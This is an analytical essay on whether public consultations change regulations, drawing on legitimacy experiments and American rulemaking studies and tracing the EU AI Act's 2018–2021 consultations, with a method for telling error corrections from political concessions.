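Concessions may not help much either. During negotiations on TTIP, a trade agreement between the EU and the United States, the European Commission gave ground to its critics on substance and procedure, including the design of investor protection and the publication of documents. According to Zeitlin and colleagues, this failed to placate the opponents, who had already mobilised.

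None of these studies is about AI. *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults presented in April 2026, examines how understanding AI affects people's willingness to take part in policymaking. That is a separate question from whether taking part, or hearing that others did, makes people accept the resulting policy.

### Who gets invited

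Citizens' low opinion of the business-only committee suggests that a lopsided consultation can add little legitimacy. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, examined this on a larger scale, with more than 9,300 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Participants read about two imaginary decisions, on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and on limits to sugar in drinks. Each description said whom parliament had invited to a hearing and whether the decision matched what business wanted and what environmental or consumer groups wanted.

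Participants then rated the legitimacy of the process on a five-point scale. The table shows how many points the rating fell compared with a process that invited both sides equally and a decision that suited both.

| | Effect of who was invited | Effect of whose wishes the decision met |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | −0.95 | −0.34 |
| More business groups, or business only | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| More campaign groups, or campaign groups only | −0.33 | −0.10 |

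Shutting out both sides lowered participants' rating of the process nearly three times as much as hearing them and deciding against both. It also had a larger effect than participants' own opinions of the policy, since moving from strong opposition to strong support for the decision raised the rating by about 0.65. Participants were judging the process, so the invitations naturally affected the rating more than the result did. One of the three questions asked whether policymakers had taken all relevant views into account, which is close to asking who was invited. But the answers to the other two, on whether the process was fair and democratic, followed the same pattern.

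A decision that favoured the under-represented side did not make up for leaving it out. Suppose parliament invites mostly car makers, and they point out a flaw that environmental groups also wanted fixed. Fixing it improves the law and gives the environmental groups what they wanted, but the public will probably still rate the process lower because the hearing was unbalanced. There was a further penalty of about 0.13 points when business groups dominated the hearing and only business got its way.

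How much people object to business dominance depends on what they believe about business. Participants in Britain and the United States who thought the two sides equally rich and equally representative of society were almost indifferent to which had more seats, while those who thought business much richer and much less representative objected strongly to its dominance. Rasmussen and Reher note that groups could exploit this by improving their own image or attacking their opponents', so a process might gain or lose legitimacy even if the same groups attend.

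Different audiences may also want incompatible things. In *A Double-Edged Sword?*, a study of regulation in Belgium, van Heerebeek and Bursens expect close collaboration between regulators and companies to look more legitimate to groups that represent companies and more suspicious to groups that represent the public. A code of practice that companies helped write and then signed could have both effects.

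### When people see their advice ignored

Inviting citizens to advise a government can also backfire. Van Dijk and Lefevere (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, 2022) told 3,102 Belgians about an imaginary panel of randomly selected citizens that the government had asked for advice on transport. Depending on the version, the government adopted all, some or none of the panel's recommendations. A comparison group read about a government that made the same policy without a panel.

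When the government followed the panel's advice in full, people tended to think better of the government, the process and the policy than the comparison group did, and when it followed none, they thought worse. So a government that intends to ignore its citizens would do better not to ask them. Van Dijk and Lefevere explain this much as the psychologists explained the behavior of the students with the work target. Setting up a panel takes money and effort, so people see it as a sign that the government cares what they think, and discarding the advice suggests that it doesn't.

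*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a milder result from a similar experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. When the government ignored the panel, the gain in legitimacy disappeared but didn't turn into a loss. Together, the two experiments suggest that a visibly ignored panel doesn't increase legitimacy and may reduce it.

Ignoring an ordinary comment period may not carry the same risk. A citizens' panel produces a single list of recommendations, which a journalist can check against the law. An open call produces hundreds of contradictory replies, so almost any decision agrees with some of them, and an official can always say that the ministry listened. Commenters on an AI rule who speak too late often don't know it, unlike the students who spoke after the decision.

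The public doesn't expect much from consultations. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey in 33 member countries. On average, 32 per cent of people thought a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and 39 per cent thought taking part could have a moderate or significant influence. Only 8 per cent had taken part in one during the past year, so most people's beliefs about consultations must come from the news, from other people or from a general view of politicians. The imaginary articles in the Belgian experiment described the consultation clearly and briefly, so they probably gave a better impression of it than people get of real consultations.

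### Questions with no error to correct

Many decisions about AI contain no error for commenters to find, where an error means something that defeats the rule's own stated aim. When people disagree about the aim, or about how much of one good thing to give up for another, no fact will show that one of them is mistaken. This is the best defence of a consultation that can look like a trick because it makes people feel better about a rule without changing the text.

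The choice to concentrate the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems is an example. Lima and colleagues (2026) report that 55 per cent of business respondents to the European Commission's earlier consultation agreed with limiting requirements to such systems, compared with 39 per cent of citizen respondents. Some of this disagreement may be factual, such as over how often other systems cause harm. But two people could agree on all such facts and still differ, because one cares more about the cost to small companies and the other about the few people whom an unregulated system would injure. The citizens chose whether to respond, so their answers don't show what Europeans in general think, but the Commission can still learn from the responses that the question divides people.

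Whatever the Commission decides, somebody will lose, but it can hear the losers out, take their interests seriously and give them reasons. On this view, a fair hearing has value in itself, just as a defendant has a right to speak even when the evidence is overwhelming. The legitimacy it creates is normative as well as perceived. Counting changes to the text would not measure that legitimacy, because an official who listened to both sides and then kept every word of the draft may have done nothing wrong.

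Consultation can, however, be criticised as "participation-washing". Mona Sloane and colleagues used the term in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which deals mainly with the people whom companies and researchers involve in building AI systems. They warned that such projects can extract people's knowledge and labour while making the system appear ethical. The criticism also applies to a government that consults in order to be seen consulting, because participants give their time, usually unpaid, and the government gains their endorsement.

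Bunea, in *Do consultations matter for stakeholder support for policy proposals?*, recommends that policymakers find out what stakeholders consider a fair consultation and design consultations accordingly, to make proposals more legitimate. This advice is sensible, but an official could follow it fully, and invite a balanced committee of the kind that Belgians liked best, without any intention of changing the proposal.

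The defence and the charge are compatible because they apply to different consultations. A judge who has written the verdict before the trial does not give the defendant a hearing, however long the defendant talks. Likewise, a consultation on a question of value is a hearing only if the official might be moved by what people say. There may be no error to detect (*d*) or recognise (*v*), but the replies must still reach the drafter (*r*), who must still be free to change the text (*c*). An unchanged text is therefore poor evidence of participation-washing. It would be more revealing to ask officials what reply would have changed their decision, because if they can't think of one, the consultation was for show.

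The defence also doesn't excuse a government from consulting on questions of value. India's ministry shortened the deadline for obeying takedown orders after comments had closed. Setting that deadline means weighing the harm a fake image does in a few extra hours against the risk of hastily removing lawful speech. That judgement is largely a matter of values, so a fair hearing should count there.

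### Can a consultation reassure people without correcting anything?

Defenders of consultation might object that reassurance and correction are the same thing, because people trust a procedure to the extent that it can correct its mistakes. Zeitlin and colleagues' first experiment offers some evidence for this. Of all the features they varied, the one that most increased support for a procedure was monitoring a pesticide after approval, with the option of taking it off the market if it had unexpected bad effects. This made people 22 percentage points more likely to support the procedure, compared with 15 points for considering all the relevant science instead of only the manufacturer's own studies, and 8 points for considering the effects on small and organic farmers.

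Under Estlund's theory, too, a ministry gains no extra authority by inviting comments that never change a draft, at least on questions that have right answers.

But people can respond only to corrections they know about. EU law already allowed the authorities to withdraw pesticides from the market, and they had done so with neonicotinoids, which are dangerous to bees. Zeitlin and colleagues suspect that many citizens were unaware of this. If so, the procedure got little credit for being able to correct itself. In the Belgian packaging experiment, by contrast, readers gave credit for a consultation although nothing in the article suggested that it had corrected anything. So either effect can occur without the other, even if people would prefer to have both.

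They may be harder to separate over time. Each of these experiments asked people to react to one invented decision, whereas trade associations and campaign groups respond to many consultations and can compare the drafts with the final texts. Inviting a balanced set of participants is probably less likely to win them over. Beyers and Arras mention a survey of stakeholder organisations by Agné and colleagues, which did not find that consultation made global governance more legitimate.

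Governments could help the wider public make the same comparison by publishing the comments and saying which ones changed the text. People could then base their trust on whether the consultation had corrected errors. But publication would also expose a ministry that had ignored every comment, and the Belgian panel experiment suggests that the ministry might then be worse off than if it had never asked. A government that wants consultation only to reassure the public therefore has a reason to stay vague about how it used the comments.

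## How to tell what a consultation changed

When a government doesn't explain clearly how it used the comments, outsiders have to infer this, usually from the draft, the final text, some of the comments and any official replies. These documents often show that a clause changed and that somebody had asked for the change. It is harder to show that the request caused the change, and harder still to show that the drafter was fixing an error rather than pleasing someone.

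### A procedure

The first step is to list the issues raised, counting each requested change to one clause for one reason as a separate issue. A 40-page submission may contain thirty issues, while ten thousand copies of a form letter may contain one. If the government has published the comments, the list should come from them and not from an official summary, which may leave out awkward issues. The next step is to note whether each issue points to an error or only asks for a different policy. This is best done before reading the final text, because an objection tends to look sounder once the drafter has accepted it.

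The next step is to compare the draft with the final text, looking for changes in meaning. Software that measures how similar two passages are can't do this reliably. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, a study of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Fan and Yao (2026) used such software to sort 116 revised obligations, and it classified 58 as rewordings and 58 as substantive changes. They then read the same obligations without seeing the software's results and asked whether a company would have to do anything differently to comply. They counted 100 substantive changes, 15 rewordings and one obligation that had not changed.

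A clause may change after a comment for some other reason, so the next step is to look for one. A new minister may have taken office, a court may have ruled, or a company may have made its case in private. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, developed a rule on formaldehyde in the 1980s. At one stage a senior official met a lawyer for the industry's trade association every month, while union representatives who asked for meetings got no answer. The agency's long index of documents for the rule does not list any of the industry meetings.

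Some influence comes even earlier. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski point out that American agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposal. Only earlier drafts, minutes or interviews can reveal anticipatory changes made at that stage. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, suggests that agencies may also "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can appear responsive when they retreat. Anyone comparing the proposal with the final version would then credit the commenters with a change that the agency had already planned.

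The next evidence to consider is the drafter's stated reason for the change. It is most convincing when it contains a fact that a commenter supplied and the edit fits that fact. OSHA once proposed letting builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a partly finished concrete structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses persuaded the agency that neither was likely to take structural loads into account, so the final rule required approval from a "person qualified in structural design". This was a correction because the draft would have let people approve loads they had not checked.

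With this information, most issues fit one of four classes.

| Did the text change? | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A comment revealed an error, and the drafter changed the text for that reason | Correction |
| Yes | The drafter wanted someone's support and had learned of no error | Concession |
| No | The drafter replied to the comment | Acknowledgement |
| No | The drafter did not reply | No response |

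Some changes will be unrelated to the comments and belong outside the table. Others will be impossible to classify with confidence as corrections or concessions, and it is better to report them as unclear than to guess. An acknowledgement doesn't reflect badly on the drafter, because many comments are wrong. A consultation should be faulted for the number of reported errors that remain in the final text.

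### One edit, two explanations

Suppose a draft rule requires hospitals to report any serious malfunction of a diagnostic AI system within 24 hours, so that the regulator can warn other hospitals that use the same version. Two commenters ask for more time. A hospital engineer explains that it takes about two days to find out which version was running, so the regulator couldn't tell from a report filed within 24 hours which hospitals to warn. A hospital association writes that its members will oppose the whole rule unless the deadline is extended. The final rule allows 72 hours.

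The same edit could be the correction of an error, if the regulator made it because of the engineer's letter, or a concession, if it did so to keep the association's support.

The regulator's published explanation won't establish whether it corrected an error or gave in to pressure, because a regulator that gave in would also prefer to cite a technical reason. Suppose a regulator would mention the engineer's point 95 per cent of the time when correcting an error and 80 per cent of the time when giving in to pressure. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after reading an explanation that mentions the point, put the chance of a correction at only 54 per cent.

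Internal records would help more. For example, the regulator's staff may have emailed other hospitals, before the association wrote, to ask how long the version check takes. If such an email turns up in 40 per cent of corrections and 5 per cent of concessions, finding one would raise the chance that the change was a correction to about 90 per cent. Minutes of a meeting at which an official offered 72 hours in return for the association's support would suggest that it was a concession.

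The size of the edit is another clue. The engineer's evidence supports 48 hours, so the third day needs some other explanation. It may be a margin for weekends or what the association wanted.

When both letters may have played a part, it helps to ask what the regulator would have done if only the engineer had written. If it would still have extended the deadline, the change was a correction, even though it also pleased the association. If it would have extended the deadline only under pressure, the engineer's letter just gave the regulator a respectable reason for doing so.

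Real commenters seldom put threats like the association's in writing. According to Fan and Yao, Libgober and Rashin read comments on high-stakes American financial rules and found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Commenters may rarely make threats, or they may make them by telephone. Either way, a file of polite technical comments does not rule out a concession.

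### What researchers find in American rulemaking

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where agencies publish proposed rules, the comments on them, replies to significant comments, and the final rules. Researchers can so compare thousands of texts, but they disagree about how much the rules change.

Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions. He broke each proposed rule into obligations, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment", and looked for each one in the final text. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used language models to make a similar comparison for rules from 44 agencies. Fan and Yao looked at 29 EPA rules in this way.

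| Study | Proposed obligations that survived, unchanged or modified |
|---|---|
| Leahey | 32% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 57% |
| Fan and Yao | 98% |

The studies cover different rules, but a gap this large probably has more to do with how the researchers decided whether two sentences express the same obligation. Leahey's method relies on sentence structure, so if an agency keeps a duty but thoroughly rewrites the sentence, the duty appears to have been dropped, as he acknowledges. Fan and Yao's software accepted much looser matches. So Leahey's result doesn't show that criticism defeated two-thirds of what agencies proposed.

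He also found about 6,700 obligations in the final rules that had no counterpart in the proposals. Some must be old duties reworded. The rest resemble those that India's ministry added after comments closed.

#### Changes that nobody asked for

Knowing how often agencies revise clauses that nobody mentions helps show whether comments cause revisions. Fan and Yao matched 70,075 comments to 12,243 proposed obligations. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest.

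The 168 heavily discussed obligations produced about 116 revisions, compared with about 87 at the ordinary rate. Even if comments caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 29 of the 116. They may account for fewer, because the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule. The EPA may revise controversial rules more heavily throughout.

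Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations, so roughly nine-tenths of the revisions must have been to obligations for which Fan and Yao found no comment. They may have missed some comments, because more than half of the EPA's comments are available only as attachments, which many organisations use for their submissions, and they read only a sample of those. But the share is so large that other causes, such as review by the White House budget office or staff changing their minds, probably explain most revisions.

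Spangher and colleagues took comments on provisions that the agency later modified and asked a language model whether the new text reflected each comment. The agency had adopted the commenter's wording for 10.8 per cent of the comments and responded in its own words to another 11.8 per cent. The other three-quarters were merely on the same topic or had asked for something the agency rejected. A change to a clause is therefore weak evidence that a comment on it had influence.

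#### Which requests succeed

Shapiro studied 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, on which commenters had raised 708 issues. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of these issues, but their willingness to agree depended on the kind of comment.

| Kind of comment | How often the agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
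| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal argument | 14% |

This is roughly what we would expect if drafters mostly fix errors that are easy to recognise and remove. A commenter can demonstrate an ambiguity by giving two readings of the sentence, and the agency can clear it up without conceding anything. But an agency that accepts a legal objection may have to abandon part of the rule. Its lawyers will also have checked the draft already, so more of the legal objections may be wrong.

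A comment's success also depends on who has the relevant knowledge. Wagner and colleagues examined 125 rules from three agencies, using the agencies' replies to significant comments. OSHA rejected most comments on its health rules, which depend on toxicology and cancer studies. It accepted nearly two comments for every one it rejected on its safety rules, which cover matters like guardrails and scaffolding. The researchers suggest that companies and workers may know more than officials about workplace equipment, whereas OSHA's scientists had already formed their own view of the health evidence.

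Agencies' accounts of which comments they accepted seem fairly reliable. In Spangher and colleagues' data, agencies adopted a commenter's wording in the final rule 74 per cent of the time when they said they agreed, and 2.6 per cent when they said they disagreed. This makes studies like Wagner's more credible as a record of what changed, though an agency that accurately reports accepting a comment may still not be open about its reasons.

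#### Does business get its way?

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Wagner's evidence on the EPA complicates this. Companies and trade associations wrote 89 per cent of the comments on 38 rules requiring companies to test chemicals, yet the agency rejected about twice as many comments as it accepted. But of the changes whose direction the researchers could determine, 91 per cent weakened the requirements.

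The rejections may show that EPA staff judged the comments on their merits, or that companies had already won the points they cared about most. Wagner and colleagues could not rule out either explanation. For an average rule, the EPA recorded 28 contacts with outsiders before publishing its proposal, 8 comments during the consultation and 15 contacts afterwards. In the three cases the researchers studied closely, officials had either negotiated the proposal with industry or relied on industry to write it. A count of accepted comments can understate an industry's influence when the industry helped write the draft.

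Fan and Yao found that organisations' comments were associated more with rewordings, and individuals' comments more with substantive changes. The finding depends on guessing from a comment's title whether an organisation sent it, so it is weak evidence against Yackee and Yackee. With a stricter rule for guessing, organisations were in the majority on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few for a comparison.

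### A million copies of one comment

Open calls sometimes attract very large numbers of replies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, received about 25 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, many of them from organised campaigns. Such campaigns are also common on a smaller scale. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, describes one that urged people to write to the Department of Agriculture about food assistance, and *Public Pressure* reports that most comments in American rulemaking come from organised campaigns.

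Agencies seem to take little notice of mass comment campaigns. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Prasad and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Mendelson (2011) describes a proposal to let companies own more broadcasters in the same market. The FCC received over a million comments on it, 99.9 per cent of them opposed, but kept to its position.

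Smaller differences in the number of comments may not matter much either. In Shapiro's study, agencies were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised an issue than when one did. In Fan and Yao's study, the EPA revised obligations about as often when commenters opposed them (62.3 per cent) as when they supported them (68.3 per cent). But Tran and colleagues read work by Yackee and others as showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content.

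An agency looking for errors in a draft can usually ignore the number of comments, since more copies of the same letter don't mean that more people have read the draft. The number matters more for questions of values, such as how much to worry about a few companies owning most of a city's broadcasters. *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that agencies should take such expressions of public preference more seriously. If the FCC had changed its mind because so many people objected, it might have been right to do so, but it would not have been correcting an error.

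Which groups agree may be more informative than how many people comment. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are especially likely to change their rules when comments come from coalitions of diverse organisations. A drafter has good reason to listen when groups that normally disagree report the same problem. But a broad coalition also has more political allies, so the finding doesn't show whether agencies were correcting errors or making concessions.

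### Do agencies learn from comments or just defend themselves?

Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 for *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026). In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the study, agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. This fits the finding about well-resourced groups, since they are the ones that can afford to sue.

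Wagner and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that deliberation with outsiders influences rules, and that the acceptance rates are too high for comment periods to be largely symbolic.

The numbers hardly conflict, although Wagner emphasises the cases where there was a change or at least partial agreement, and Love emphasises the rest. If two-thirds of citations come without a change, a third come with one. Shapiro found changes on 42 per cent of issues, and Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed at least partly with 36 per cent of the comments they answered. These studies count different things, but each found a change or at least partial agreement for a substantial minority of comments or issues.

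Researchers who count rules instead of comments will find much more influence. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 agency offices, 49 said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. This could be true even if each comment had a low success rate. The rules Shapiro studied raised an average of 59 issues each. If every issue had a 5 per cent chance of changing the rule, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of rules would still change.

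The same official can also do both, writing careful answers to comments she rejects and amending the rule in response to those that persuade her. Love's account fits legal objections particularly well, since Shapiro found that they drew the longest replies and the fewest agreements. Wagner's account fits OSHA's safety rules, where outsiders knew things that officials didn't.

Defending a rule can lead an agency to correct it. *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), a guide for people who want to challenge rules in court, explains that even one substantive comment can make a rule legally vulnerable, because a court may strike it down if the agency did not address the criticism adequately. An official writing the reply may find that she has no good answer and fix the clause. She acted because she feared a lawsuit, but the change is still a correction because it removes an error that the comment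 revealed. If she had a good answer and gave way only to avoid a court case, the change would be a concession.

Love's result is also a reason for caution about using citations to measure influence. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and found that the commission responded more to high-quality comments than to powerful members. But Kinnard counted a citation in the final rule as a response, and a citation may only acknowledge the comment.

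### When there is no rule to compare

In the EU, the European Commission often consults before it proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend the proposal. They can undo a correction that the Commission made, or fix an error that it missed without ever having read the comments. Researchers therefore need to compare several texts. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Heike Klüver compared interest groups' submissions on 56 proposals with the Commission's position before and after consultation. The Commission tended to move towards the side whose groups together supplied more information, had more public support and had more economic power. The effect of information is consistent with the Commission learning from the submissions, while the effect of economic power looks more like concession.

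Written submissions at least give outsiders a text to compare with the policy. To trace a meeting's influence, they need to know who said what and what was in the draft beforehand. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes how the Commission recently fast-tracked several packages of amendments, partly through online meetings attended mainly by interest organisations.

A more basic problem is that much consultation on AI leads to no binding rule. Tran and colleagues collected 40 American consultations on AI, run by ten federal agencies, that had drawn 13,698 comments. They included only those that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Many had still not led to regulation, so the researchers could describe the evidence commenters sent but had no outcome against which to measure its influence.

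The American success rates are a poor guide to consultations in which a ministry asks open questions about AI. Shapiro's 54 per cent success rate for clarifications comes from agencies that had published a detailed legal text and, under American law, had to answer significant comments on it. A ministry asking open questions has no text to clarify and often no duty to answer.

The procedure still works if the investigator compares what officials believed before and after the consultation. Suppose a ministry assumes in a discussion paper that a developer can recall an AI model after releasing it for anyone to download. Commenters point out that nobody can recall the copies, and the ministry drops the assumption from its final report. The ministry has corrected an error, although no law has changed. Whether the correction matters depends on what happens next, so the investigator has to trace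 the claim through later documents. If the ministry proposes a rule two years later and leaves out a pointless recall duty, the comments on that rule won't show that earlier commenters prevented the mistake.

The FCC has worked in a similar way for decades. Between 1990 and 2007, only 11.4 per cent of its initial notices contained the text of a specific proposal. The others asked the public to help define the problem and suggest solutions. Wagner and colleagues see promise in this approach. Officials who have not yet committed to a text are freer to act on what they hear, but outsiders then have no draft to compare with the result. The effects of the consultations most likely to prevent errors may therefore be the hardest to prove.

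## What was still open to change in the EU AI Act's consultations

In 2018, 2020 and 2021, the EU asked for comments on its plans for AI, and the AI Act became law in 2024. The Act's history is a good test of the fourth condition for a correction, the drafter's freedom to change the text (*c*). Each consultation opened after somebody had already made important choices, and the people drafting the text changed along the way.

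### The expert group's red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write voluntary ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. Twenty-three members came from companies such as Google, IBM and Nokia. According to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, industry had 26 seats, or half the group, when lobbying associations were included.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the group's four ethics experts, said that he and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document, he said, and succeeded. In March 2019, Metzinger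 (2019) told a panel at the European Parliament, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

The group dropped the red lines before it consulted the public. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked early draft contained them, but the draft opened for comment on 18 December 2018 listed "critical concerns" instead. The group admitted that its members disagreed about how serious these concerns were and asked commenters for their views. Commenters could still argue for restoring the red lines, but the group was aiming for consensus, so the members who had wanted them removed would have had to change their minds.

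The group also had little time to consider the comments. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The timetable in Metzinger's slides shows the group meeting on 14 February to seek agreement in principle on the first two chapters. Reading every comment by then would have meant getting through about 40 a day, including weekends. The group did plan to write a summary of the main points with its replies.

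Metzinger had drafted the red lines and lost, so he is not a neutral witness. The leaked draft supports his account of what changed, but not of who changed it. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who also sat on the group, supports him on that point. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough by "a very diverse" group.

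Academics, rather than industry, pushed for at least one of the cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and the group reduced it to a footnote recording that many members thought such risks unrealistic. The group seems to have conceded this to keep two respected names on the document.

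Metzinger called the whole exercise "ethics washing", meaning ethical debates held to delay or replace regulation, though he thought the guidelines were the best in the world. In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines.

The law that the new Commission proposed in 2021 drew several of these red lines. It banned social scoring by public authorities, restricted live facial recognition by the police and required chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It left out autonomous weapons because the Act does not cover military uses. Metzinger had lost the argument over a voluntary document, but a different drafter could reopen it two years later.

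### A questionnaire about a law already promised

In her political guidelines for the 2019–2024 Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation. The Commission then published a White Paper, a document setting out policy options, on 19 February 2020. So whether to regulate was already largely settled when the consultation on the White Paper opened.

The Commission had also chosen a risk-based approach. In June 2019, the expert group had recommended matching rules to risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports. The White Paper drew on the group's guidelines to propose requirements for high-risk systems on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. But two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission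 had ignored its own advisers.

The consultation ran for almost 17 weeks, until 14 June 2020. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), its questionnaire covered support for AI development, options for regulation, and safety and liability. It drew 1,216 replies, 460 of which did not identify the respondent.

Respondents used a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important") to rate six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible legal requirements. The table gives estimated averages for the 505 organisations based in the EU, about 40 per cent of which were businesses. Not all of them answered every question.

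| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Campaign and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the others and less keen on strict rules, but they still rated the requirements as important. Technology companies wanted about the same strictness as other businesses (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance). The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The estimated business score for legal requirements was about 4.4 where the industry was weakest and about 4.1 where it was strongest.

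The Commission learned from these answers how much support its plans had and who was likely to resist, but it could learn little about errors. A rating of 5 for human oversight does not show whether a particular clause on oversight would work, and in 2020 there was no clause to read. The French aerospace company Thales complained that the questions emphasized concerns more than opportunities. Respondents could also add comments or attach position papers, and drafters would have been more likely to learn something unexpected from those.

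The percentages also need careful interpretation. EDRi's *Public consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), a guide from a network of digital rights groups, suggested answers to the questionnaire for its supporters. This was not improper, but the answers of people who followed the guide were not independent assessments of the White Paper.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), published with the proposed law, described respondents as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention", and the scores confirm this. But the Commission had promised to legislate before the consultation, so the replies endorsed a decision it had already made. It could also cite the European Parliament's request for legislation in October 2020, which included a draft.

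The requirements for high-risk systems changed little between the White Paper and the proposal. The main change was a new list of banned practices. Commenters had asked for bans, as had members of Parliament and campaigners outside the consultation, and the timing is consistent with influence from any of them.

### Comments on a finished proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and invited comments on it. It received fewer comments than in 2020, but people could now discuss actual articles. For example, *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, criticised the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by their physical features). It also asked for more bans, more duties for organisations that use AI systems, and a broader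 public database of high-risk systems. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) likewise combined an analysis of the text with recommendations.

This was much better than the questionnaire for finding errors, but the Commission had already finished its draft. It would pass the feedback on to the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which now had the power to amend the text but had not asked for the comments. Commenters who wanted a change therefore had to persuade a new set of people, and organisations that could afford to lobby them directly had an advantage.

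The adopted Act includes several of Access Now's requests in some form. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, places more duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, and requires public authorities to register their use of such systems in the EU database. But these campaigners spent the next two years making the same case to Parliament, so their success cannot be credited to the 2021 feedback alone.

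#### A thesis on what survived

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) tried to trace the submissions through to the final law. He analysed 326 of the position papers submitted in 2020, using rules he wrote to search each sentence for language associated with themes such as fundamental rights or innovation. About 9 per cent of sentences matched. He then sorted the papers into six clusters by the themes they stressed, and measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes resembled the mix in the White Paper and in the adopted Act.

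Businesses wrote about 14.5 per cent of the papers in the cluster that stressed rights, so the clusters did not simply divide business from campaigners. Papers that concentrated on regulatory design lost the least similarity between the White Paper and the Act, and those that stressed innovation or industry's concerns lost the most. Lake concludes that demands survive lawmaking when officials can turn them into duties and procedures, while broad appeals to values or competitiveness fade.

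The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A law has to specify supervisors, procedures and penalties, so it would contain more regulatory language than a White Paper even if nobody had commented. Shared themes also don't show shared opinions, since papers for and against a ban on facial recognition could both score highly on biometrics. Liability became less prominent, as the filter would predict, but the Commission had moved it into a separate proposal in 2022, which could also explain the change.

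Lake's study also has problems of execution. He writes that the pattern was already visible in the Commission's proposal, but he compared only the White Paper and the final Act. He also interprets negative values as greater similarity to the Act in the caption of his cluster chart, but as less similarity in the text. If the caption were right, industry would have gained the most. Lake acknowledges that he measured correspondence and did not establish influence. His thesis is best treated as a hypothesis about which demands are easy to write into law.

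### Facial recognition in public places

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban* reports that in January 2020 the Commission was considering a five-year ban on facial recognition in public places, but soon changed its mind. The White Paper, published a month later, classed the technology as high-risk instead, according to Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high-risk category*. The public consultation had not started when the Commission changed its mind, so commenters could not have caused the change.

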